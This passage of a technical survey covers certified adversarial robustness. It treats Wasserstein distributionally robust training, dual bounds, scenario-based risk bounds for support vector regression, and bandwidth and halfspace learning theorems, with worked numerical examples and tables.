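For a deep network, users can only estimate the worst-case penalty in the TRADES bound with an attack. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) avoids this problem by changing what the attacker may do. The attacker has no fixed radius but incurs a transport penalty for every change. If this penalty is large enough, a simple search provably finds the worst case, and users can then estimate a bound from the training data.

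### An attacker with a budget

The attacker takes the data distribution $P$ and turns it into another distribution $Q$ by moving probability from some inputs to others. The least cost of doing this is the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$, which Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare to the cheapest way of turning one pile of dirt into another. Here the cost of a move is its squared Euclidean length, and the attacker may not change labels:

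$$W(P,Q)=\min\;\mathbb{E}\,\|X'-X\|_2^2 .$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing an input $X$ from $P$ with an input $X'$ from $Q$ that has the same label.

The attacker may choose any $Q$ with $W(P,Q)\le\rho$, where the transport budget $\rho$ limits the average squared distance that inputs move. With $\rho=0.25$, the attacker can move every input by 0.5, or move 1% of inputs by 5 and leave the rest alone. An attack radius instead limits how far each input can move. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that an attack radius also limits a Wasserstein distance, but a version that counts only the longest move.

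### The dual bound

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss of a trained model on input $x$ with label $y$. For a transport penalty $\gamma\ge0$, the penalised loss is

$$\ell_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big].$$

This is the loss after the attacker's most profitable move, minus the price of that move. It follows from the definition that every move from $x$ to $x'$ satisfies

$$\ell(x',y)\le\ell_\gamma(x,y)+\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

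Averaging this over the cheapest way of turning $P$ into $Q$ puts the average loss under $Q$ on the left. On the right, the average squared distance is at most $\rho$. Therefore

$$\max_{W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\gamma].$$

The inequality holds for every $\gamma$. For continuous losses, the lowest value of the right-hand side equals the left-hand side, a property called strong duality.

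Nobody knows $P$, so Sinha and colleagues replace the average over $P$ with an average over $n$ training examples and add a sampling error. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

$$\max_{W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\text{(a term of order }1/\sqrt n).$$

Another way to allow for sampling error would be to set the budget large enough that the true distribution lies within that distance of the training data. This works badly with many input variables, because the distance between $n$ samples and the true distribution shrinks only like $n^{-1/m}$ in $m$ dimensions, according to results that Kuhn and colleagues cite. With ten variables, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as much data.

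The bound limits the average loss after a shift in the distribution. Since a misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, dividing the bound by 0.69 gives a bound on the error rate. For example, an average loss of at most 0.1 means an error rate of at most 14.4%.

### A regression example

Mehrabi and colleagues solve the case of linear regression exactly. Suppose a predictor $\theta^\top x$ has $\|\theta\|_2=1$ and makes an error of size $|e|$ on some input. Moving the input a distance $s$ in the most harmful direction raises the error to $|e|+s$, so the attacker maximises

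$$(|e|+s)^2-\gamma s^2 .$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the penalised loss grows without limit as the move gets longer (unless the error is zero). If $\gamma$ is above 1, the move that maximises it is $s=|e|/(\gamma-1)$, which gives a penalised loss of $\gamma e^2/(\gamma-1)$.

Now let the average squared error be 1 and the transport radius, $\sqrt\rho$, be 0.5, so that $\rho=0.25$. The bound is $0.25\gamma+\gamma/(\gamma-1)$:

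| $\gamma$ | Transport term $\gamma\rho$ | Average penalised loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 3.00 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 3.61 |

All five bounds hold for the same predictor, and the lowest, 2.25, is the true worst case. In general, if $R$ is the average squared error on clean data, the worst case is $(\sqrt R+\sqrt\rho\,\|\theta\|_2)^2$, and the penalty that gives this bound is $\|\theta\|_2^2+\|\theta\|_2\sqrt{R/\rho}$.

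At $\gamma=3$, the attacker moves each input by half the size of its error, which uses exactly the budget of 0.25. At $\gamma=2$, the attacker would move each input by the full size of its error, which would use 1 on average. Each penalty's bound is exact only at the budget its attacker uses, so the bound for $\gamma=2$ is exact at a budget of 1, where it equals 4, and loose at 0.25.

In Javanmard and colleagues' example, where the attacker could move each input by at most 0.5, the same predictor's error under attack was only about 2.05. The transport attacker raises the error more because it can move inputs farther where the error is already large.

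It also creates a larger trade-off. In the same example, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error shrinks the true coefficients to 42% of their size, compared with 52% for a fixed radius. This raises the clean squared error from 1 to 1.33 and lowers the worst-case error from 2.25 to 1.87.

### From shifted distributions to altered inputs

A transport bound also covers ordinary attacks, which move each input by at most a fixed Euclidean distance $r$. The average squared distance is then at most $r^2$, so the bound with $\rho=r^2$ applies to the average worst-case loss at that radius. When the loss is cross-entropy, dividing the bound by 0.69 gives an upper bound on adversarial risk.

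That bound can be very loose, as a calculation based on Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, shows. They study the probability of a mistake directly, with no surrogate loss. If $D$ is the distance from a random input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong (zero if the input is already mislabelled), and moving an input costs its distance instead of the square, then the highest error rate the attacker can cause with budget $b$ is

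$$\min_{t>0}\big\{\,bt+\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,1-tD)]\,\big\}.$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of inputs and every other input lies exactly 0.1 from the decision boundary. If an attacker can move each input by at most 0.05, adversarial risk stays at 5%. A transport attacker, limited only by an average distance of 0.05, can move half of all inputs by 0.1 each and raise adversarial risk to 55%. The 55% figure is the relevant one if the whole data source might drift, with some inputs changing a lot, but it is far too pessimistic for someone who is sure that no input will change by more than 0.05.

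For a finite data set and a small enough budget, the worst-case error rate is the clean error plus $b/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest distance $D$ among correctly classified inputs. Minimising this rate means first making as few errors as possible, then maximising the distance from the boundary to the closest correctly classified input.

### Why the price has to be high

Computing the penalised loss requires finding the attacker's best change to the input. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, finding the worst change within fixed limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using smooth units and a large transport penalty.

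Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved. The loss then has an upward curvature of at most $H$ in any direction, while the penalty $\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$ has an upward curvature of $2\gamma$ in every direction. If $2\gamma>H$, the loss minus the penalty always curves downwards, so it has a single peak that repeated small steps uphill will reach. In the regression example, $H$ is 2, which is why $\gamma$ had to exceed 1. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma\ge H$, for any measure of distance with a curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has a curvature of 2, so $\gamma>H/2$ is enough.

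The same condition restricts the guarantee to small shifts. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so the attacker moves each input by the length of the loss gradient divided by $2\gamma$. If that gradient is never longer than $G$, no input moves further than $G/H$ once $2\gamma$ exceeds $H$. The user can still insert a larger budget $\rho$ into the bound, but the transport term grows by $\gamma$ for every unit of $\rho$, and the search is no longer guaranteed to succeed if $\gamma$ falls below $H/2$.

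Training works like min-max adversarial training, with the penalty $\gamma$ in place of the radius and 15 gradient ascent steps for each example. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The user sets $\gamma$ in advance, but the budget for which the bound is tightest is known only after training, because it is the average squared distance the attacker moves the examples. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore fixes how steeply the bound rises with the budget, but not its value at zero budget, which is the average penalised loss.

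### What the certificates looked like

Sinha and colleagues computed certificates for two tasks. In the first, a tiny network classified points in a plane as near the centre or further out, with an empty ring between the two classes. A penalty of $\gamma=2$ was high enough for the search to succeed on all the training data. At the budget where the certificate was tightest, it nearly matched the worst-case loss measured on test data.

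For the second task, MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of a training image (9.21). The trained network had at least 99% clean accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. The single-peak condition held for 98% of training images. For the other 2%, the search may miss the worst move and make the certificate too low. Their suggested check of the condition is approximate, because it measures curvature at the training images, whereas the condition has to hold wherever the search might go.

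Their plots also leave out the sampling error, so the curves are not valid bounds for the full distribution. The missing term is probably large and grows with the richness of the model class. In their simplest version, it is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of network parameters and $n$ is the number of training examples. When the two are equal, this factor is 1 before any constants are applied. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses.

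The transport term shows which attacks such a certificate could cover. With a cross-entropy loss and $\gamma=0.37$:

- At a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the transport term adds about half a percentage point to the bound on adversarial risk.
- At a radius of 0.5, it adds about 13 points.
- At a radius of 1, it adds about 53 points.

The usual maximum-norm radius for MNIST, 0.1, allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.8. For a change that large, the transport term alone is 2.9, more than four times the level at which the bound exceeds 100%. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty to allow larger attacks, the single-peak condition failed for over 10% of images, and they describe the method as a heuristic in that range.

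A set of new test images gives a better certificate. Once training is over, the inequality holds exactly for the test images themselves, with no allowance for the richness of the model class:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}\ell(x',y_i)\;\le\;\gamma r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\gamma(x_i,y_i).$$

If the penalised loss lies between 0 and $M$ and $\gamma$ is chosen beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality extends this bound to the full distribution by adding $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$. The earlier condition on $\gamma$ still applies.

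### Losses with a limited slope

There is a way to avoid the search altogether. Charge the attacker for distance instead of squared distance, and suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ (the most it can change per unit of distance). If $\gamma=K$, no move can gain more than it costs, so the attacker stays put and the penalised loss equals the ordinary loss. The dual bound becomes the Lipschitz bound of Kuhn and colleagues:

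$$\text{worst-case average loss}\;\le\;\text{average loss}+bK,$$

where $b$ is the largest average distance the attacker may move the data. With an average loss of 0.1, a constant of 2 and a budget of 0.05, the worst case is at most 0.2. Training that penalises $K$ therefore lowers a bound on the loss under a shift, and networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit use the same principle for single inputs.

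The bound depends on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, even far from the data. Squared error gets steeper without limit, and the count of mistakes jumps at the decision boundary, so $K$ is infinite for both and the bound gives no finite limit. Mehrabi and colleagues give an approximation for small budgets that uses typical slopes instead. When the budget is measured in squared distance, the loss rises by about $\sqrt\rho$ times the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient. In the regression example, that length is 2, and the approximation gives a rise of 1, while the true rise is 1.25. The approximation is more realistic than the Lipschitz bound, but it isn't a guarantee because it ignores terms of order $\rho$.

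### Counting the training points that matter

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* describes a method that bounds adversarial risk itself, but only for models obtained by convex optimisation. Its main example is support vector regression, which predicts an interval by placing a band around a fitted line or curve. A prediction is wrong when the true value falls outside the band. Each data point has an attack region around it, and adversarial risk is the probability that any part of a new point's region falls outside the band.

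The method has four steps:

1. Choose a finite perturbation set, such as the original point and four copies shifted up, down, left and right.
2. Fit the band to all the copies, with a penalty for each training point that has a copy outside it.
3. Count the training points whose attack region is not entirely inside the band, together with those that have a copy exactly on its edge. Call the total $s$.
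4. Convert $s$ into a lower and an upper bound on adversarial risk, which hold together with probability at least $1-\beta$.

The points with regions outside the band are mistakes on the training data. The points on the edge measure overfitting, because they hold the band in place. If we delete any other point and refit, the band does not change, and it still contains that point's entire region. So only the $s$ counted points could have gone wrong had they been new, and $s/N$ is a sensible estimate of the risk, where $N$ is the number of training points. The upper bound is at most

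$$\frac sN+\frac{2\sqrt{s+1}}{N}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(s+1)}+4+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\beta}\Big)+\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N},$$

and a numerical calculation gives a tighter value. No separate test data are necessary, and the result holds for any distribution in which the outputs do not pile up on single values.

The paper compares five bands fitted to 500 artificial data points, with $\beta=0.0001$:

| Copies used in training | Penalty for points outside | Half-width of band | $s$ | Adversarial risk |
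|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Four, on the edge of the attack region | 4 | 0.426 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| Four, 1.5 times as far out | 4 | 0.460 | 4 | at most 4.4% |
| None | 0.05 | 0.200 | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| Four, on the edge of the attack region | 0.05 | 0.247 | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |

Robustness here makes the prediction less precise. At the higher penalty, widening the band by 13% halves the upper bound from 11% to 5.5%. This is certified control because the user can change the perturbation set or the penalty and compute a valid bound for each result. However, $s$ is unknown until the band is fitted.

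A second test used 1,350 measurements from NASA flights of a scale-model aircraft that stalled and then recovered. The band predicts lift from two angles. Training with 15 altered copies of each point made the band 18% wider and lowered the upper bound on adversarial risk from 12% to 2.9%. Data from four other flights gave rough estimates of the risk of 7.6% and 1.4%, both within their computed ranges. These are weak checks, because each estimate is four times the share of points outside the band.

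Training uses only a few points from the attack region, but the bounds cover the whole region because step 3 checks all of it. For a straight band and a ball-shaped region, this means finding the nearest point on the band's edge, which is easy. For complicated curves the check can be hard, and the paper suggests testing a grid of points instead. The bound then covers only the changes on the grid, and an attacker may find a harmful one between grid points.

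The convexity requirement excludes deep networks. Classification is also difficult, even with convex training, because the proof needs new points to have zero probability of landing exactly on the edge. This is harder to ensure when the output is one of a few labels. The paper predicts extensions to both cases but does not prove them.

### The price of tuning on the data

The same paper has a parameter $R$ that a user can tune after training. It appears in a bound on ordinary error when new data come from a shifted distribution, at an average distance of at most $\mu$ from the training distribution. The shift can move at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of the data further than $R$, since otherwise the average distance would exceed $\mu$. Any other point that goes wrong counts as a successful attack of radius $R$ on the original point. With probability at least $1-\beta$, therefore,

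$$\text{error after the shift}\;\le\;U(s_R)+\frac{\mu}{R},$$

where $s_R$ is the count for attack regions of radius $R$ and $U$ converts it into the upper bound. Raising $R$ increases the first term and decreases the second. It has no effect on the model or its true error, and serves only to find the best available bound. The user has to supply $\mu$, which the training data cannot reveal.

In the paper's example, the model is the smallest convex shape around 500 random points in a disk of radius 1, and a new point outside the shape counts as an error. With $\mu=0.001$, the best of 30 values of $R$ was 0.023, which gave a bound of 20.9% on the error rate. Two deliberately harmful shifts produced error rates of 7.2% and 11.8%, so the bound is less than twice the higher rate.

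Each of the 30 bounds may fail with probability $\beta$, when the training data happen to be misleading, and picking the lowest favors bounds that are too low. Kuhn and colleagues discuss a related effect in training, the optimizer's curse. Suppose two models both have a true risk of 20%, and independent estimates put each at 18% or 22% with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 19% on average, so the selected model tends to look better than it is.

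The remedy is to require all the bounds to hold at once. The probability that at least one of $h$ bounds fails is at most $h\beta$, so the user can claim the lowest bound with confidence $1-h\beta$. With $\beta=0.001$ for each of 30 values, confidence falls from 99.9% to 97%. To keep 99.9%, the paper divides $\beta$ by 30. This raises each bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $\beta$. For $s=32$ and $N=500$, the bound from the formula above rises by about 2 percentage points.

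The rule applies to any parameter that a user tunes by comparing certificates. If the user trains 30 classifiers with different penalty weights, certifies each on 10,000 test inputs and keeps the best, the Hoeffding term at 99% confidence rises from 1.5 percentage points to $\sqrt{\ln(30/0.01)/20{,}000}$, or 2.0 points. The count $h$ has to include discarded settings, and the user must fix the list of settings before looking at the test results.

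Sinha and colleagues need no such correction for $\gamma$, because their bound, computed from the training data, holds for all penalties, budgets and models in the class at once. This makes the sampling error term larger, because it has to allow for every model that training could have produced.

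## Learning algorithms with a robustness guarantee set in advance

For a few learning algorithms, a theorem bounds boundary volume or adversarial risk as soon as the user has chosen the parameters. Bounds from surrogate losses and from data, by contrast, depend on quantities known only after training. The theorems need strong assumptions about the data, and most leave a constant unspecified.

### Bandwidth and the attack radius

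Zhang, Peng and Yang analyse a method whose parameter is a bandwidth. The analysis uses their two-sided bound on adversarial excess risk, which we can check one input at a time. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has the positive label, and let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|$. The Bayes classifier is wrong at $x$ with probability $\tfrac12-\Delta$.

- If no attack can change the prediction at $x$, the adversarial excess risk there equals the clean excess risk. It is 0 if the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier and $2\Delta$ otherwise.
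- If an attack can change the prediction, the attacker can cause an error whatever the correct label is. The adversarial excess risk is then $1-(\tfrac12-\Delta)=\tfrac12+\Delta$. Clean excess risk plus boundary volume is either $1$ or $1+2\Delta$, and $\tfrac12+\Delta$ is at least half of either number and at most the whole.

Averaging over inputs, with $C^*$ for the clean error of the Bayes classifier, gives

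$$\tfrac12\big[C(f)-C^*+V_r(f)\big]\;\le\;A_r(f)-C^*\;\le\;C(f)-C^*+V_r(f).$$

A learner therefore has to keep both clean excess risk and boundary volume small. Zhang, Peng and Yang use a local polynomial classifier, which works as follows:

1. Scale the $d$ input variables to lie between 0 and 1, and cut the resulting cube into cells of side $h$, the bandwidth.
2. In each cell, fit a low-degree polynomial to the labels, coded as 0 and 1. This polynomial estimates $\eta$.
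3. Predict "positive" wherever the polynomial is at least one half.

Wide cells miss detail in $\eta$, while narrow cells contain too few examples for a reliable fit. Narrow cells can also make attacks easier, because the predicted label can alternate between neighboring cells, leaving many inputs close to a decision boundary.

The theorem describes the data with two numbers, the smoothness $\beta$ and the margin exponent $\alpha$. The smoothness limits how fast $\eta$ can change. For $\beta\le1$, moving an input a distance $t$ changes $\eta$ by at most a constant multiple of $t^\beta$. The margin exponent limits how many inputs have nearly random labels, since the share with $\Delta\le t$ is at most a constant multiple of $t^\alpha$. The inputs must also have a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere in the cube.

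Suppose that $\beta\le1$, $\alpha\beta<1$ and $h\ge r$, and that the cells are wide enough for sampling noise not to exceed the blur. With $n$ training examples, the expected adversarial excess risk is then at most a constant times

$$h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}+(nh^d)^{-(1+\alpha)/2}+r\,h^{\alpha\beta-1}.$$

The terms come from blur, sampling noise and the attacker, respectively. The cells in which the prediction can switch are mostly those where $\eta$ comes within about $h^\beta$ of one half. They fill at most a share $h^{\alpha\beta}$ of the cube, so there are at most about $h^{\alpha\beta-d}$ of them. The decision boundary inside a cell has an area of about $h^{d-1}$, so the inputs within $r$ of it fill a volume of about $rh^{d-1}$. Multiplying this volume by the number of cells gives the attacker's term, $rh^{\alpha\beta-1}$.

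Widening the cells raises the blur and lowers the attacker's term. The two are equal when $h^{\beta+1}=r$, so resisting the attack requires a bandwidth of order $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. With $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, that is 0.1 (ignoring constants), ten times the attack radius. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had found that a bandwidth of order $r$ is enough when the output is a number. A small ripple in the estimate does little harm in that case, but in classification it can change the predicted label by crossing one half.

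The best bandwidth is of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ or $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, whichever is larger. With $\beta=1$ and a million examples, the attack starts to matter at a radius of about 0.0001 for one input variable and about 0.1 for ten. With ten variables and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, limited data alone already contribute about 0.18 to the bound on excess risk, so a small attack adds little, and the higher radius is not a sign of robustness.

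No other method can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof uses data in which $\eta$ repeatedly dips below one half and comes back, a milder version of the striped example. If a dip has width $h$ and depth $h^\beta$, a classifier that ignores it adds about $h^{\beta+1}$ to clean error. A classifier that follows it exposes a further share of about $r$ of the inputs to attack. At $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, both choices cost about $r$. The margin condition allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ such dips, for a total of

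$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

Even a user who knew the distribution exactly would face this added risk. When $\alpha\beta>1$, the unavoidable added risk falls to order $r$. If $\eta$ is smoother in some input variables than in others, only the least smooth variable determines the attack term.

Much of the added risk comes from the attacker's ability to tailor each change to the trained classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang cite an earlier result by Xing and colleagues in which the attack term is only $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ when changes are random or chosen without reference to the trained classifier. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $r=0.01$, this term is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for the tailored attack.

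### Capping the loss of clean accuracy

A user may be willing to give up only so much clean accuracy. Suppose the cap on expected clean excess risk is $\varepsilon$, and it has to hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions. Blur alone contributes $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, so the cap limits the bandwidth to about $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$. For $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that the lowest possible attack term is of order

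$$\begin{cases} r^{\alpha\beta} & \text{if } \varepsilon\le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\[2pt] r\,\varepsilon^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))} & \text{if } r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}<\varepsilon\le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},\\[2pt] r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is larger.}\end{cases}$$

The middle line is the attacker's term at the largest bandwidth the cap allows. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $r=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, the formula gives these values:

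| Cap on clean excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.100 |
| 0.008 | 0.050 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Slightly relaxing a very tight cap has no benefit, and neither does raising the cap above 0.032. Between these extremes, halving the attack term multiplies the clean excess risk by eight.

A user who insists on the best possible rate of clean error therefore cannot always have the best rate under attack. For example, suppose there is one input variable, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the attack radius shrinks as $r=n^{-1/2}$. Without a cap on clean excess risk, the best adversarial excess risk is of order $n^{-3/8}$. If clean excess risk must stay at its best order, $n^{-1/2}$, the best adversarial excess risk is of order $n^{-1/3}$. If we ignore constants, these are 0.0056 and 0.01 at a million examples, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio keeps growing with $n$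 but reaches 10 only at $10^{24}$ examples, so the trade-off in this example is small at any realistic sample size.

### Choosing the bandwidth on held-out data

The formula for the bandwidth contains $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the user does not know. To choose side lengths without them, Zhang, Peng and Yang hold back about $n/\ln n$ of the examples and fit a classifier for every combination of side lengths 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to the attack radius, with a separate side length for each input variable. They then keep the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the held-back examples. Its expected adversarial excess risk is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks as the held-back set grows. When $\alpha\beta<d$, the selected classifier therefore reaches the best possible rate even though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. Their full method, ALPHA, repeats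 the procedure on several random splits and takes a majority vote.

The search is practical only with few input variables. With ten variables, a million examples and a very small attack radius, it would have to try about 30 million combinations.

In a simulation with 400 examples and one input variable, choosing the bandwidth by adversarial risk gave a lower adversarial excess risk than choosing it by clean error, and the advantage grew with the attack radius. The advantage came from boundary volume, which rose sharply when the bandwidth was chosen by clean error. Choosing by adversarial risk raised clean excess risk only modestly. In another simulation, with 3,000 examples, adversarial excess risk followed the shape of the cap formula. It was nearly flat for tight caps, fell over a middle range and then levelled off. Zhang, Peng and Yang traced this curve by selecting classifiers on their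 true risk, which a real user could not do.

They also tested ALPHA on 569 breast tumours, of which 212 were malignant, using three measurements of cell nuclei from digitised images. They rescaled each measurement to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08:

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.4% |
| Min-max adversarial training of a neural network | 6.8% |
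| TRADES | 7.0% |
| Nearest neighbours after removing conflicting examples | 8.9% |
| Robust version of the single nearest neighbour | 9.6% |

Each test set had about 114 cases, so ALPHA's lead over adversarial training amounts to half a case per test set. The lead came from the larger radii. The errors were measured using a shared pool of attacks, so the true adversarial risk of any of the methods could be higher than the measured error.

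The user can thus control a rate of convergence in advance by choosing the bandwidth $h$. The theorem shows how to change $h$ when $r$ or $n$ changes, but it gives no number for the risk, because the leading constant depends on properties of the data that the user would have to guess.

### Robust learning of halfspaces

With ten or more input variables, it helps to compete with the best classifier in a simpler class than the one needed to handle every smooth $\eta$. The simplest such class is halfspaces, also called linear classifiers. If the input variables are independent standard normals, the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a flat boundary is at most about $0.8r$, however many variables there are. A method that always outputs a halfspace therefore has a known limit on boundary volume before it sees any data.

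Finding a good halfspace is hard when none fits the labels perfectly. The classic efficient method instead fits a polynomial of degree about $1/\varepsilon^2$ and predicts using its sign. Its clean error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's, but Lange and Vasilyan point out that such a classifier can be extremely fragile. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, one such classifier predicts the sign of the product of 100 inputs, so an attacker can change the prediction by pushing any one of them across zero. At $r=0.01$, its boundary volume is 55%, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace.

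Lange and Vasilyan keep the polynomial and add three safeguards. They define the local noise sensitivity of an input as the probability that random noise, on a scale set by $r$, changes its predicted label. An input is isolated if this probability is high, meaning that most nearby points have the other label.

1. They fit the polynomial with limits on average noise sensitivity and on the number of isolated inputs.
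2. They turn the polynomial into a yes-or-no classifier by comparing it with a threshold. A single threshold may give low error or low noise sensitivity without giving both, so they cut the input space into four parallel slabs and use a different threshold in each.
3. A local corrector estimates each input's noise sensitivity and reverses the label of isolated inputs.

The corrector converts resistance to random noise into resistance to an attacker. Suppose fewer than 10% of the noisy copies of $x$ have a different label from $x$. Any input within $r$ of $x$ has much the same noisy copies as $x$, so if its label differs from that of $x$, it also differs from the labels of most of its own noisy copies. The corrector reverses the label of any such input, so an attacker can't change the label of $x$ by moving it a distance of $r$ or less.

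The learned classifier has a clean error of at most $\mathrm{opt}+O(\varepsilon)$, where opt is the clean error of the best halfspace, and a boundary volume of $O(r+\varepsilon)$. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a fixed multiple of". The proof covers inputs drawn from a normal distribution or another distribution with light tails and a single peak (formally, a subgaussian isotropic log-concave distribution). The running time is about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For 100-dimensional inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{200}$ steps, which is computationally infeasible.

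An outside company hired to train a classifier could, in general, plant a hidden weakness that no efficient test detects. If the classifier has Lange and Vasilyan's form, the user can run a check that rejects an input whenever a nearby one has a different prediction. If the company was honest, the check passes all but a share $O(r+\varepsilon)$ of inputs. The check can be randomised, or fully deterministic if an unproved conjecture in complexity theory holds. The user still has to measure clean error separately.

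### The boundary ratio K

The local corrector works for halfspaces because they have no isolated inputs. Suppose the positive class is instead a band between two parallel boundaries $r/100$ apart. Every input in the band is isolated, so the corrector labels the whole band negative.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, replace the corrector and cover a far larger class. A classifier has boundary ratio $K$ if its boundary volume is at most $Ks$ at every radius $s$. For normally distributed inputs, they give these values:

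| Class of classifiers | Boundary ratio $K$ |
|---|---|
| Halfspaces and balls | $O(1)$ |
| Regions where $m$ linear conditions all hold | $O(\sqrt{\log m})$ |
| Any yes-or-no combination of $m$ halfspaces | $O(m)$ |
| Convex regions in $d$ dimensions | $O(d^{1/4})$ |

The user chooses $K$, the attack radius $r$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathrm{opt}_K$ be the lowest clean error of any classifier with boundary ratio at most $K$. With high probability, the algorithm outputs a classifier $f$ with

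$$V_r(f)\le O(Kr),\qquad C(f)\le \mathrm{opt}_K+\varepsilon.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=Kr$ and adding the two gives $A_r(f)\le\mathrm{opt}_K+O(Kr)$. The labels may be noisy or follow no simple rule, but the inputs must be independent standard normal numbers.

Under this guarantee, an algorithm for this class and these inputs can nearly match the best clean error in the class while keeping boundary volume at the scale the class allows. Any accuracy the user gives up for robustness is reflected in $\mathrm{opt}_K$, because a small $K$ excludes classifiers with complicated boundaries. When $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, the algorithm also takes about as long as the best known method that ignores robustness.

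### A coordinate that certifies the local range

A natural approach would be to fit a polynomial $p$ to the labels, coded as 0 and 1, while limiting how much $p$ varies within distance $r$ of a typical input. Lange and colleagues describe TRADES as a close practical analogue. But finding the highest and lowest values of a polynomial within a ball is NP-hard, so the algorithm could not efficiently check this constraint. Capping the slope of $p$ everywhere would be easier to check, but the error would be large because $p$ could not rise sharply from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the classes.

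Their solution is to fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra coordinate, $a$, an idea they credit to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The prediction at $x$ comes from $Q(x,0)$. The values $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ are meant to be upper and lower limits on the predictions within distance $r$ of $x$. They are valid limits if, everywhere,

$$\|\nabla_xQ(x,a)\|_2\le\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

The upper limit holds because $Q$ never increases along the straight line from $(x,r)$ to $(y,0)$, for any $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$. For each unit that $a$ falls along this line, the input moves at most one unit. That movement raises $Q$ by at most the left-hand side, while the fall in $a$ lowers $Q$ by the right-hand side. Therefore $Q(y,0)\le Q(x,r)$. The same argument starting from $(x,-r)$ gives the lower limit.

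Lange and colleagues call the range from $Q(x,-r)$ to $Q(x,r)$ the danger interval of $x$. Suppose it runs from 0.3 to 0.6. If the classifier predicts "positive" when $Q(x,0)$ is at least 0.7, no attack within radius $r$ can change the prediction at $x$. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack might succeed.

Training is a convex programme, an optimisation problem in which every local minimum is a global one. It minimises the average of $|Q(X,0)-Y|$, subject to the slope condition and a limit of $O(Kr)$ on the average width of the danger intervals. The slope condition forces the extra coordinate to track an input's distance from the boundary, even though the training labels contain no information about that distance.

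The programme must also have a good solution. Pushing the boundary of any classifier with boundary ratio $K$ outwards by $a$, or inwards when $a$ is negative, gives a function of $x$ and $a$ with valid danger intervals. Their average width is exactly the boundary volume, which is at most $Kr$. But the function jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not a polynomial. Averaging it over random noise of size $\sigma$ makes it smooth enough for a polynomial to approximate, but introduces an error of about $K\sigma$. To keep this error below $\varepsilon$, Lange and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a small multiple of $\varepsilon/K$.

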